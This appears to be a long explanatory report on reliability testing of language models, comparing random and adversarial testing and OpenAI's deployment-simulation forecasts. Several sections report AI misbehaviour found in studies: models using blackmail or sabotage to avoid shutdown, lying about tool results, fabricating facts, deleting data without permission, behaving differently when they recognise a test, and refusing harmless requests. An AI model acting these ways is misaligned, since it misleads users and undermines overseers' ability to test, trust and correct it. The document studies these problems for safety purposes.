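In the invented example, θ is 0.14% and θₛ is 40%. If both kinds of test cost the same, the hunch needs only a 0.35% chance of being right. If a chosen test costs ten times as much, the hunch needs a 3.5% chance.

Choosing tests on a hunch helps less when failures are common, because no method can find more than one failure per test. With an overall failure rate of 27%, as on SWE-bench Verified, even perfect choices would find only 3.6 times as many failures as random ones. The median agent's failure rate ranged from 27% to 77% across the ten benchmarks, so Asgari and colleagues could not have seen the hundredfold gains that are possible when failures are rare. Their results also don't show whether a judge that can recognise hard tasks could find the rare prompts on which a normally reliable assistant fails.

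The hunch must also concern inputs that random tests rarely include. If a tester suspects a kind of request that makes up half of all traffic, half of a random sample will already be requests of that kind, and testing only that kind can at most double the number of failures found.

Testers often don't know how good their hunches are, but they can find out with a few tests. In the invented example, 20 tests in the pocket are almost certain to include a failure. If the hunch is wrong and all 20 pass, the remaining 1,980 random tests still have a 93.7% chance of finding a failure, compared with 93.9% for the full 2,000. Checking 20 wrong hunches would use 400 tests and lower the chance to about 89%. But if a group fails only 1% of the time, 20 tests of it have an 82% chance of all passing, so a clean result rules out only groups with high failure rates.

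## Whether fixing the failures that adversaries find makes a system more reliable

Chosen tests often find more failures than random ones, but users benefit only if the repairs remove failures that users would have encountered. Frankl and colleagues compare the methods by delivered reliability, assuming that every failure in testing leads to a repair that removes one whole failure region.

### One failure region

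Suppose a program has a single failure region, with failure rate q. A chosen test hits the region with probability d, the detection rate. The chance that T such tests all miss it is (1 − d)ᵀ. If they miss it, the failure rate is still q, and otherwise it drops to zero, so on average

expected failure rate after chosen tests = q(1 − d)ᵀ

A random test hits the region with probability q, which gives

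expected failure rate after random tests = q(1 − q)ᵀ

Chosen tests therefore deliver better reliability whenever d is greater than q. If the same budget buys C chosen tests or R random ones, and d and q are both small, chosen tests win when

d · C > q · R

A chosen test that takes ten times the resources of a random one must be more than ten times as likely to hit the failure region to be the better choice. The method that is more likely to find a failure is guaranteed to deliver better reliability only when there is a single failure region.

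### Finding more failures but repairing less

With several regions, the expected failure rate is the sum of qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ over all of them. Consider an invented program with two:

| | Failure rate in use | Chance that a chosen test hits it |
|---|---|---|
| Common region | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Rare region | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

After 1,000 tests, an adversarial tester has almost certainly found a failure, while a random tester has a 63% chance of having found one. Yet after repairs, the system's expected failure rate is 0.00090 with the adversarial tester and 0.00037 with the random tester. The adversarial tester has nearly always repaired the rare region, which caused only a thousandth of the failures, but has a 90% chance of having missed the common region. The adversarial tester would need about 10,000 tests to match the random tester's 1,000.

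In the extreme case, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare", a program has a great many rare failure regions, and testers find and repair one after another without making any real difference to users.

They also worked out how a tester should aim if the detection rates of all the regions must add up to a fixed total. It never helps to make a rarer region easier to hit than a more common one. A tester with a single test should aim only at the most common region. With more tests, the tester should spread them towards rarer regions, since the common ones have probably been fixed by then.

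The result also depends on how many failures share a cause. The invented assistant from earlier sections fails in 0.14% of conversations, with 0.04 percentage points coming from its failure pocket and 0.10 from ordinary conversations. A tester who suspects the pocket and gets it repaired lowers the failure rate to 0.10%. If the ordinary failures come from a thousand small regions, 2,000 random tests and the resulting repairs leave an average failure rate of about 0.12%, so the tester's chosen tests do better. But if one repair would remove all the ordinary failures, the random tests leave an average of about 0.03%.

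### The better method can change during testing

In another of Frankl and colleagues' examples, a program has one failure region with a failure rate of 0.001 and 19 others with a rate of 0.0001 each. The tester divides the inputs into 20 groups, with one region in each, and tests every group equally. A test in the group with the large region hits that region 5% of the time, while a test in any other group hits its small region only once in 100,000 tries.

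| Tests | Expected failure rate after chosen tests | Expected failure rate after random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 400 | 0.00226 | 0.00250 |
| 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0007 |

The chosen tests soon remove the large region and then achieve almost nothing, while the random tests gradually find the small ones. After 400 tests, random testing is slightly more likely to have found a failure (69% against 64%), but the program it leaves is less reliable. Frankl and colleagues admit that this case is contrived and the difference is small. A real tester would not know when to switch methods, because the right moment depends on which regions remain.

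One answer is to use both methods. In this example, 660 chosen tests and 658 random ones would leave an expected failure rate of about 0.00187, slightly lower than 1,318 tests of either kind would leave. Mixing does not always help. In the two-region example, 500 tests of each kind would leave 0.00058, more than the 0.00037 from random tests alone.

In *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*, Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013) proposed a strategy to overcome the limits of operational testing for programs that must be highly reliable. They reported that it improved delivered reliability, based on probability calculations and simulations. Zhao cites their later technique, RELAI testing, which aims both to improve and to assess a program's reliability.

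Frankl and colleagues conclude that if a program already fails extremely rarely, chosen tests are the only hope of improving it further. Even so, the tests may find nothing, or only failures too rare to be worth fixing, and they cannot show that the program has become reliable enough.

### Averages can hide bad outcomes

A company may care less about the average failure rate after repair than about the chance of meeting a target. Frankl and colleagues give the example of a program with one large failure region, with a rate of 0.01, and five small ones, each with a rate of 0.001. To lower the overall rate from 0.015 to the target of 0.01, the tester has to remove either the large region or all five small ones.

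Each tester runs six tests. The adversarial tester runs one test in each of six groups, each containing one region, and has a 1% chance of hitting the large region. The cases differ in how well the adversarial tester can hit the small regions.

| Method | Chance of finding a failure | Expected failure rate after repair | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | 8.7% | 0.0144 | 5.8% |
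| Chosen tests that always hit the small regions | 100% | 0.0099 | 100% |
| Chosen tests that hit each small region 70% of the time | 99.8% | 0.0114 | 17.6% |
| Chosen tests that hit each small region 50% of the time | 96.9% | 0.0124 | 4.1% |
| Chosen tests that always hit four small regions and hit the fifth 1% of the time | 100% | 0.0109 | 2.0% |

(The original paper gives 0.0010 as the expected failure rate for the perfect tester, but its assumptions imply 0.0099, because the large region nearly always survives.)

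A tester who hits each small region half the time does so 500 times as often as chance would. That tester almost always finds a failure, but meets the target less often than a random tester, who gets six chances to hit the large region instead of one.

All these examples concern a single program with known failure regions. Real testers have to choose a method before they know what is wrong with the program. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) therefore considers a population of similar programs, each with its own random selection of faults.

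Their main example has ten possible large regions, each with a failure rate of 0.002 and a 10% chance of being in any given program. It also has 20 possible small regions, each with a failure rate of 0.00002 and a 90% chance of being in the program. A chosen test hits each region in the program with probability 0.000135, whatever the region's size.

| Tests | Average failure rate, random | Average failure rate, chosen | Programs with a large region, random | Programs with a large region, chosen |
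|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00236 | 0.00236 | 65% | 65% |
| 8,192 | 0.00031 | 0.00078 | Almost none | 29% |
| 16,384 | 0.00026 | 0.00026 | Almost none | 10% |
| 32,768 | 0.00019 | 0.00003 | Almost none | 1.2% |

After 16,384 tests, the two methods have the same average failure rate. But chosen testing leaves a tenth of programs with a large failure region, and those programs fail at least seven times as often as the average. After twice as many tests, chosen testing has a much lower average failure rate but still leaves more very unreliable programs than the other method.

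Pizza and Strigini found a similar pattern with an "ideal" debugger, who knows every place where a failure region might be and needs only one test to check each. With 52 possible regions, this debugger is certain to remove every failure in 52 tests. But if testing stops before the 40th test, random testing gives better reliability on average. At 40 tests the averages are equal, but 21% of the ideal debugger's programs still contain a large failure region, compared with 3.5% of the randomly tested ones.

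Chosen testing leaves even more bad programs when faults cluster. Suppose that in the main example a tenth of programs contain all ten large regions and the rest contain none. The average failure rates don't change, but after 8,192 chosen tests, 8.9% of programs still have two or more large regions, compared with 4.1% when the regions occur independently. Random testing leaves almost no such programs in either case.

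Pizza and Strigini conjecture, from a few examples, that random testing makes the quality of the finished program more predictable, even in many situations where chosen tests give better quality on average. Similarly, a red-teaming routine that works well for most of a company's models could miss a common failure in the next one.

### Repairing a language model

The model of delivered reliability assumes that testers notice every failure and that each repair removes the whole failure region without causing new failures. These assumptions are doubtful even for ordinary software. Frankl and colleagues point out that how testers find a failure can affect what they think caused it, and so how they repair it.

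The assumptions are harder to defend for language models. Developers often repair a model by training it on examples of better behaviour. The training changes parameters that the model also uses for unrelated answers, so developers cannot be sure how much of the failure region the repair removes or what else it changes.

Suppose a repair removes a share r of a region with failure rate q, and causes new failures at a rate a. Then

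expected failure rate = q − [1 − (1 − d)ᵀ] · (r · q − a)

The part in square brackets is the chance of finding the region. The repair reduces the failure rate only if r · q is greater than a. If a is larger, a tester who is better at finding the region makes the system less reliable.

In the invented assistant, repairing the pocket perfectly would prevent 400 failures a day. But if the repair also made the assistant refuse one extra harmless request in every 2,000 ordinary conversations, it would add about 500 failures a day, and the overall failure rate would go up. The company might still want the repair if a pocket failure did much more harm than a needless refusal.

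An imperfect grader slows both methods down. If it detects only half the failures in a region, testers need about twice as many tests to have the same chance of getting the region repaired. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, no number of tests will get it repaired.

### Do repairs carry over to new situations?

Anthropic had found that AI models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios, for example to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. The rate of misconduct, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a training set almost three times as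 large lowered it to about 1%.

Training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misconduct in held-out audits, which covered situations unlike the training examples. The failure region extended well beyond what the test covered, and the repair had mainly removed the part that the test could detect. Someone who saw only the test results might therefore wrongly conclude that nearly the whole region was gone. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

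Anthropic had used this kind of training on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never used blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

Less direct training generalised better. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. This achieved the same improvement on the original tests with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and produced the best score for overall misbehaviour on a broader assessment. Adding variety to other safety training also helped. The researchers still think direct training makes sense for a narrow problem, such as a weakness to one trick, but developers then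 have to judge correctly whether the problem is narrow.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with training against attacks in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. A model can learn to refuse an elaborate attack and still comply with a simple rewording of the same harmful request. They argue that existing methods protect a model well around each training example, but that the examples cover too little of the language people use. Models they trained on more varied and natural requests resisted a range of attacks considerably better than models trained with earlier methods.

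Repairs can also work against attacks that were not in the training data. *IH-Challenge* (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the highest-priority instruction when instructions conflict. The model became more robust to held-out attacks, including some from human red-teamers. These attacks used the same kinds of task as the training data, so the result is better evidence of robustness to new attacks than to new situations. On one task from outside the dataset, the score rose from 0.96 to 0.99.

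### Do repairs cause needless refusals?

A developer can stop a model from answering harmful requests by training it to refuse more often, but the model may then refuse harmless requests that look similar. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes a change to models that made them refuse harmful prompts more often, but also refuse some harmless ones they had answered before. The newly refused harmless prompts tended to be closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless than those the models still answered.

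The content of the training examples affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on refusal statements, on explanations of why a request was unsafe, or on both. The models trained only on explanations refused the fewest harmless requests. This held for training sets of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports experiments that added harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts to the training data. Compared with training on refusals alone, this reduced both needless refusals and unsafe answers. Also adding general examples of helpful answers reduced needless refusals further, but produced more unsafe answers than adding only the dangerous-sounding prompts.

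When the researchers replaced helpful answers from an outside dataset with checked answers from the model itself, needless refusals on a standard test fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one training set-up and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another. Unsafe answers increased modestly.

Repairs often cause needless refusals, but not always. GPT-5-Mini's score on *IH-Challenge*'s check for needless refusals improved from 0.79 to 1.00 as the model became more robust. That check uses prompts chosen because they were likely to reveal needless refusals, so it doesn't measure how often the model needlessly refuses ordinary requests. To find out whether a repair has lowered the overall failure rate, a developer also needs a random sample of ordinary requests, graded for both needless refusals and harmful answers.

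### Why old tests lose their value

After a repair, developers usually rerun the tests that prompted it. A failed test shows that the repair did not work or that an old problem has returned, but a pass is much weaker evidence, as Hamlet and Taylor warned.

A language model can even appear to improve on old tests when nobody has repaired anything. Suppose an adversarial tester tries 1,000 prompts, each of which makes a model fail 10% of the time, and keeps the 100 or so that produced a failure. If the tester reruns those 100 on the same model, about 90 will pass. For a fair comparison, the tester has to run both the old and the new version on the kept prompts and leave out the results used to select them.

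Random tests lose value in the same way. Suppose 2,000 random conversations with the invented assistant reveal three failures, and the developers repair all three. All 2,000 conversations now pass, whether the repairs removed every failure the assistant had or each fixed only one conversation in a million, leaving the failure rate at about 0.14%. In the second case, a fresh random sample of 2,000 would have a 94% chance of showing at least one failure.

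Earlier results still count for something if the new version is probably better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much. If the old system's failure rate is p, and an assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse, then before any new tests

highest possible expected failure rate = 1 − (1 − p) · c

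With complete confidence, this limit equals the old failure rate, so the assessor cannot claim any particular improvement. With 99% confidence and an old failure rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 1.1%, eleven times the old rate. The formula is very cautious because it allows for a worse system failing every time.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a calculation that seems cautious can give an overly optimistic answer. In this calculation, an assessor who is certain that the new system is better than the old one starts from their beliefs about the old one and updates them with new test results.

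Suppose, as an invented example, that an old system is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.01%, and that a repair is certain to reduce a 1% rate to 0.2% but would leave a 0.01% rate unchanged. The new system then passes 500 fresh random tests. An assessor who started from the old system's two possible rates would now expect a failure rate of about 0.02%. The correct figure is about 0.06%, because 500 passes almost rule out a failure rate of 1% but are much weaker evidence against 0.2%.

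The simplest safeguard is to keep some tests out of both training and repair decisions. These tests become less useful too if developers check the results after every repair and keep making changes until the model passes. For random testing, developers can draw a new sample from recent traffic, and most of the work is grading it. Adversarial testers need to search the new version for failures again, including in situations very different from those that prompted the repair.

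## Whether test results predict failure rates after release

A company that has repaired and retested a model still has to predict how it will behave after release. One way to compare testing methods is to use each one to forecast an unreleased model's failure rates, then see which forecast was closest once the model is in use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this for several GPT-5 models and published the results in June 2026. They call their method, a form of operational testing, "deployment simulation".

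### Replaying old conversations with a new model

For the simulation, software first removes identifying details from conversations that people had with the current model. Williams and colleagues then pick user messages from these conversations uniformly at random and delete everything after each one. The unreleased model writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. The researchers add any they want to track, finalise the grading instructions for every category, and record, as their forecast, the share of replies that the grader flags. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the share it flags with the forecast.

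If Q_old and Q_new are the operational profiles before and after the release, and p(x) is the probability that the new model's reply to x is a failure, then

forecast = Σₓ Q_old(x) · p(x)

actual rate = Σₓ Q_new(x) · p(x)

The failure rate in the test equals the failure rate after release if people use the new model as they used the old one and the model behaves in the simulation as it does in the product. An adversarial test draws its cases from an unknown distribution instead of Q_old, the distribution of the old model's use.

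The study covered four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Each forecast needs a previous model's traffic, so the four releases allowed three sets of forecasts. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the other three models. They left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results may not hold for the traffic they excluded.

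For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or misstating what a tool had returned.

### The rival forecasts

The adversarial rival was OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covered nine of the harmful-content categories. A failure rate on these prompts is not a failure rate in use, so Williams and colleagues had to convert one into the other. For each category, they fitted a line to the results of three earlier models:

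log(rate in use) = α · log(failure rate on the prompts) + β

They then used the line to turn GPT-5.4's score into a forecast. This resembles Hewlett-Packard's conversion factor for its computer terminals, but three models are very few for estimating two unknowns. OpenAI also did not design the prompts for forecasting. The comparison therefore shows how well one company's existing adversarial tests forecast failure rates, but leaves open how well adversarial tests designed for forecasting could do.

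The second rival forecast was that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common with the new model as with the old one. It requires no tests of the new model.

### Forecasting the direction of change

A company may mainly want to know whether a kind of misbehaviour is about to become more common. Williams and colleagues forecast this by comparing the old and new models' simulated rates and, separately, the models' scores on the Challenging Prompts.

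There were 27 changes across nine categories and three releases, and 13 of them were by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes, and the Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7.

Extremism accounted for three of the Challenging Prompts' six wrong predictions. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the scores were tied, and a tie counted as wrong. But the actual rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8, and then rose to 4.6. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the Challenging Prompts seven times, which is too small a difference to be strong evidence that the simulation predicts better.

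For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the Challenging Prompts 9 times, not much better than guessing. Developers cannot know before release which changes will be large, so the simulation's 12 out of 13 on the larger changes overstates how reliable a forecast is at that point. Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts 16 times.

### Forecasting the rate

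Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error as the ratio of the larger rate to the smaller, so a forecast of 5 or 20 has an error of 2 if the actual rate is 10. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across the three releases was 1.5. The forecasts also correlated strongly with the actual rates, but even a forecast of no change would probably correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others.

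The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

| Misbehaviour | No change from GPT-5.2 | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | – | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | – | 206.8 |
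| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

The simulation's forecasts were closer to the failure rates after release than those from the Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories they share. The forecasts from the prompts were far too low for extremism and non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.4 did not fail on any of the prompts in these two categories, which led to forecasts of 0.1 and 0.7, but its failure rates in use were 4.6 and 11.4.

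Overall, the simulation did not predict failure rates better than assuming they would stay the same. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how probable the observed number of failures was under each forecast, which gives common failures more weight. Compared with assuming no change, the simulation did worst on fabricated facts, where its forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5, and best on lying about tools, where it predicted a threefold rise almost exactly.

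If the researchers had left out the category for fabricated facts, the simulation would have won the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a later model, notes that the grader for this category is less precise than others, so a larger share of what it flags is not a real failure. But if they had left out the category for lying about tools, the simulation would have lost by much more, so the overall result depends heavily on a few categories.

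The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed by less. Part of this difference comes from the grouping itself, because the no-change forecast's error is the size of the change and so is always larger in the first group.

### When the researchers made their forecasts

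Developers who test their own method could adjust it until it appears to work. To guard against this, Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes, both of which had made a rival forecast look worse than it was.

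In the table, a p-value is the probability that the simulation would do at least this well against the other method if the two were equally accurate.

| Version | Beat no change | p-value | Beat Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

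The final p-value of 0.047 is just below the conventional 0.05 threshold, but Williams and colleagues do not treat it as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts they made entirely before the release did not clearly beat either rival.

The same grader labelled both the simulated and the real replies, so a forecast could look accurate even if the grader overlooked half of all failures. The study therefore tests how well a simulation predicts what OpenAI's graders will flag. For the dishonesty categories, the graders also read the model's written reasoning, so they could miss a model that kept its intentions out of that reasoning.

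### Why some forecasts were wrong

A simulation can fail because people send the new model different requests, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after the release. This gives a "self-replay" rate, and the ratio of the forecast to the actual rate splits into two parts:

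forecast / actual rate = (forecast / self-replay rate) × (self-replay rate / actual rate)

The first part shows the effect of changes in traffic, because the model and the simulator are the same in both rates. The second shows the effect of flaws in the simulator, because both rates come from the same traffic. If one part makes the forecast too high and the other makes it too low, they partly cancel, so an inaccurate simulator can still produce an accurate forecast.

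With a perfect simulator, the largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so flaws in the simulator account for a factor of at least eight. Chance cannot explain the gap, because the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 comes from about three failures in about 200,000 replayed conversations, and the actual rate would have produced about 70.

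Williams and colleagues suspect the errors arose mainly because they generated the simulated replies with different software from the product's, a problem they have since fixed. They concede that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the forecasts.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour did better with calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it before that model's release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI identified in ChatGPT traffic over the period, so this is one success, on a fairly common failure. A simulation of this size can miss failures too rare to appear in its sample.

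### Changes in use

Changes in traffic caused smaller errors than the simulator did, but each forecast covered only a few months and a model much like its predecessor. Even so, the rate in a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. Users did not cause all of this variation, because OpenAI was also updating the models' standing instructions at the time.

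Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to cover seasonal changes in use, but they now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

Recent conversations still cannot show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had. If a new model is the first that can manage a user's bank account, the old logs will contain few or no requests to do so. Q_old(x) is close to zero for those requests, so replaying more old conversations will not help. Adversarial testers can write such requests and find out how the model fails on them, but not how often users will send them.

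### Later forecasts

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the simulation "still experimental" and said that the estimates were sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to fairly check those forecasts against what happened. For GPT-5.6, it instead reported how well the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's actual rates from GPT-5.5's conversations. The median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour. This tests the simulation but not the assumption that use will stay the same.

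The two methods indicated different problems with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. On the Challenging Prompts, its share of acceptable replies fell from 80% to 71% for gore and hardly changed for sexual content. In the simulation, the rate of disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The only other significant change in harmful content was a drop in bad replies about mental health.

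Both warnings could be right, because a model can get worse on the hardest requests for gore without failing noticeably more often in ordinary use. But OpenAI used a lenient significance test, under which about one in ten comparisons could look significant by chance, and did not correct for testing many categories.

No outside group appears to have repeated the study. An exact replication would need private conversations from both before and after a release, which only the developer has.

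### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is another reason a test result might not carry over to real use. If a model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested, a tester will underestimate its failure rate even if the requests are typical. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

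Williams and colleagues measured awareness of being tested in three ways, using GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. Other copies read the model's written reasoning and looked for statements that it was in an alignment test, or for any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it. The researchers compared real conversations, simulated ones, and traditional evaluations, including mathematics questions, coding tasks and tests for deception.

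| | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 27% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

Most of the 5% of real conversations that looked like tests involved schoolwork or people trying out the model. Traditional evaluations were recognizable by their exam-style questions or requests to put the answer in a file called "solution.py".

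The first row shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it does so while working. GPT-5.2 classified every run of SWE-Bench, a set of coding tasks, as a test. In its reasoning during those runs, it never mentioned an alignment test, although it considered grading or monitoring in 29% of them.

The model showed slightly less suspicion that it was being tested in simulated conversations than in real ones. One participant in a forum discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues attributed this to tools. In real use, a tool may return an error or a file may change unexpectedly, and the model may take this as a sign of a test. The chat simulation had fewer such surprises.

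The Challenging Prompts may forecast rates less accurately because OpenAI chose them for having made earlier models fail. Evaluation awareness is probably not the reason, since these prompts also came from real users, and OpenAI says that tests of this kind don't have that problem. Awareness is a bigger problem for adversarial tests built around invented scenarios, such as those designed to tempt a model into sabotage.

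### Agents need simulated tools

An agent that edits files, runs programs and sends messages is harder to simulate than a chatbot because its next step depends on what its tools return. The files and websites it used in the original session may have changed. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could also cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent, Codex. The simulating model had access to the original session and a copy of the code as it was at the time. It could also look up past tool responses and read, but not change, some network services.

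In a test of the simulation's realism, a judge model compared a real and a simulated version of the same session and had to pick the real one. Without any of this extra information in the simulation, the judge wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The two later comparisons used a newer judge model, which picked the simulated version 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for GPT-6 Astra.

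The GPT-5.6 simulation passed a rough check against real use. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often than GPT-5.5 do things that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model. It did not publish the predicted and observed increases side by side, although it had done so for GPT-5.4.

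OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models on simulated replays of the same 54,218 coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra had 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Using real conversations had made ChatGPT simulations hard to tell from real use, but this was less true when a more capable model worked with simulated tools.

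If awareness of being tested explained why Astra behaved better than Sol, the gap should shrink in tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such awareness. In those tasks, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer overall. This is reassuring, although a model could recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

The problem was greater in adversarial tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Astra for deception and sabotage in six artificial scenarios. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 41% of runs at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Because of this awareness and its short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave in use.

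### Testing without access to real conversations

Independent researchers and governments usually cannot see people's private conversations with companies' models, so they cannot draw a random sample of current use. Williams and colleagues tested whether public data could replace such a sample. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with older ChatGPT models. The users got free access and agreed to have their chats published.

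The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent traffic. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, a little better than chance.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the grader worked without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

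*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) looked more closely at WildChat, using five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to check whether a model meets a strict limit on failure rates.

Testing on old conversations could still reveal a new failure. Calculator hacking did not exist when people wrote the WildChat conversations, yet GPT-5.1 did it about as often in response to them as in actual use.

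The forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six categories linked to longer tasks and tools as for the other categories. WildChat contains few such tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 graded the models' replies to 10,000 prompts and flagged anything it rated as misaligned. Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, which creates scenarios designed to bring out serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

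Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for this agreement. Models that behave well in ordinary conversations may also behave well in dangerous situations, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the serious misbehaviour it is meant to detect. If the second explanation is right, a sample of ordinary conversations could match Petri's ranking and still give little information about the worst failures.

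They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. A different judge produced almost the same ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

An outside tester with WildChat can make a forecast but can't check it, because the actual failure rates are also private. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that companies compare public collections of conversations with their own traffic and publish how far apart the results are. Newer collections would also need to include long tasks that use tools, where forecasts from WildChat were least accurate.

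## What tests can show about very rare failures

Developers can check a forecast against real traffic only if the failures are common enough to appear there. A serious failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in any test. The tester then has to work out how much evidence a set of tests without a failure provides.

### What a clean random sample rules out

Suppose a tester draws n conversations at random from expected use and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is θ, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The tester can reject any rate at which this chance would be below 5%. The highest rate that remains is the one where

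(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

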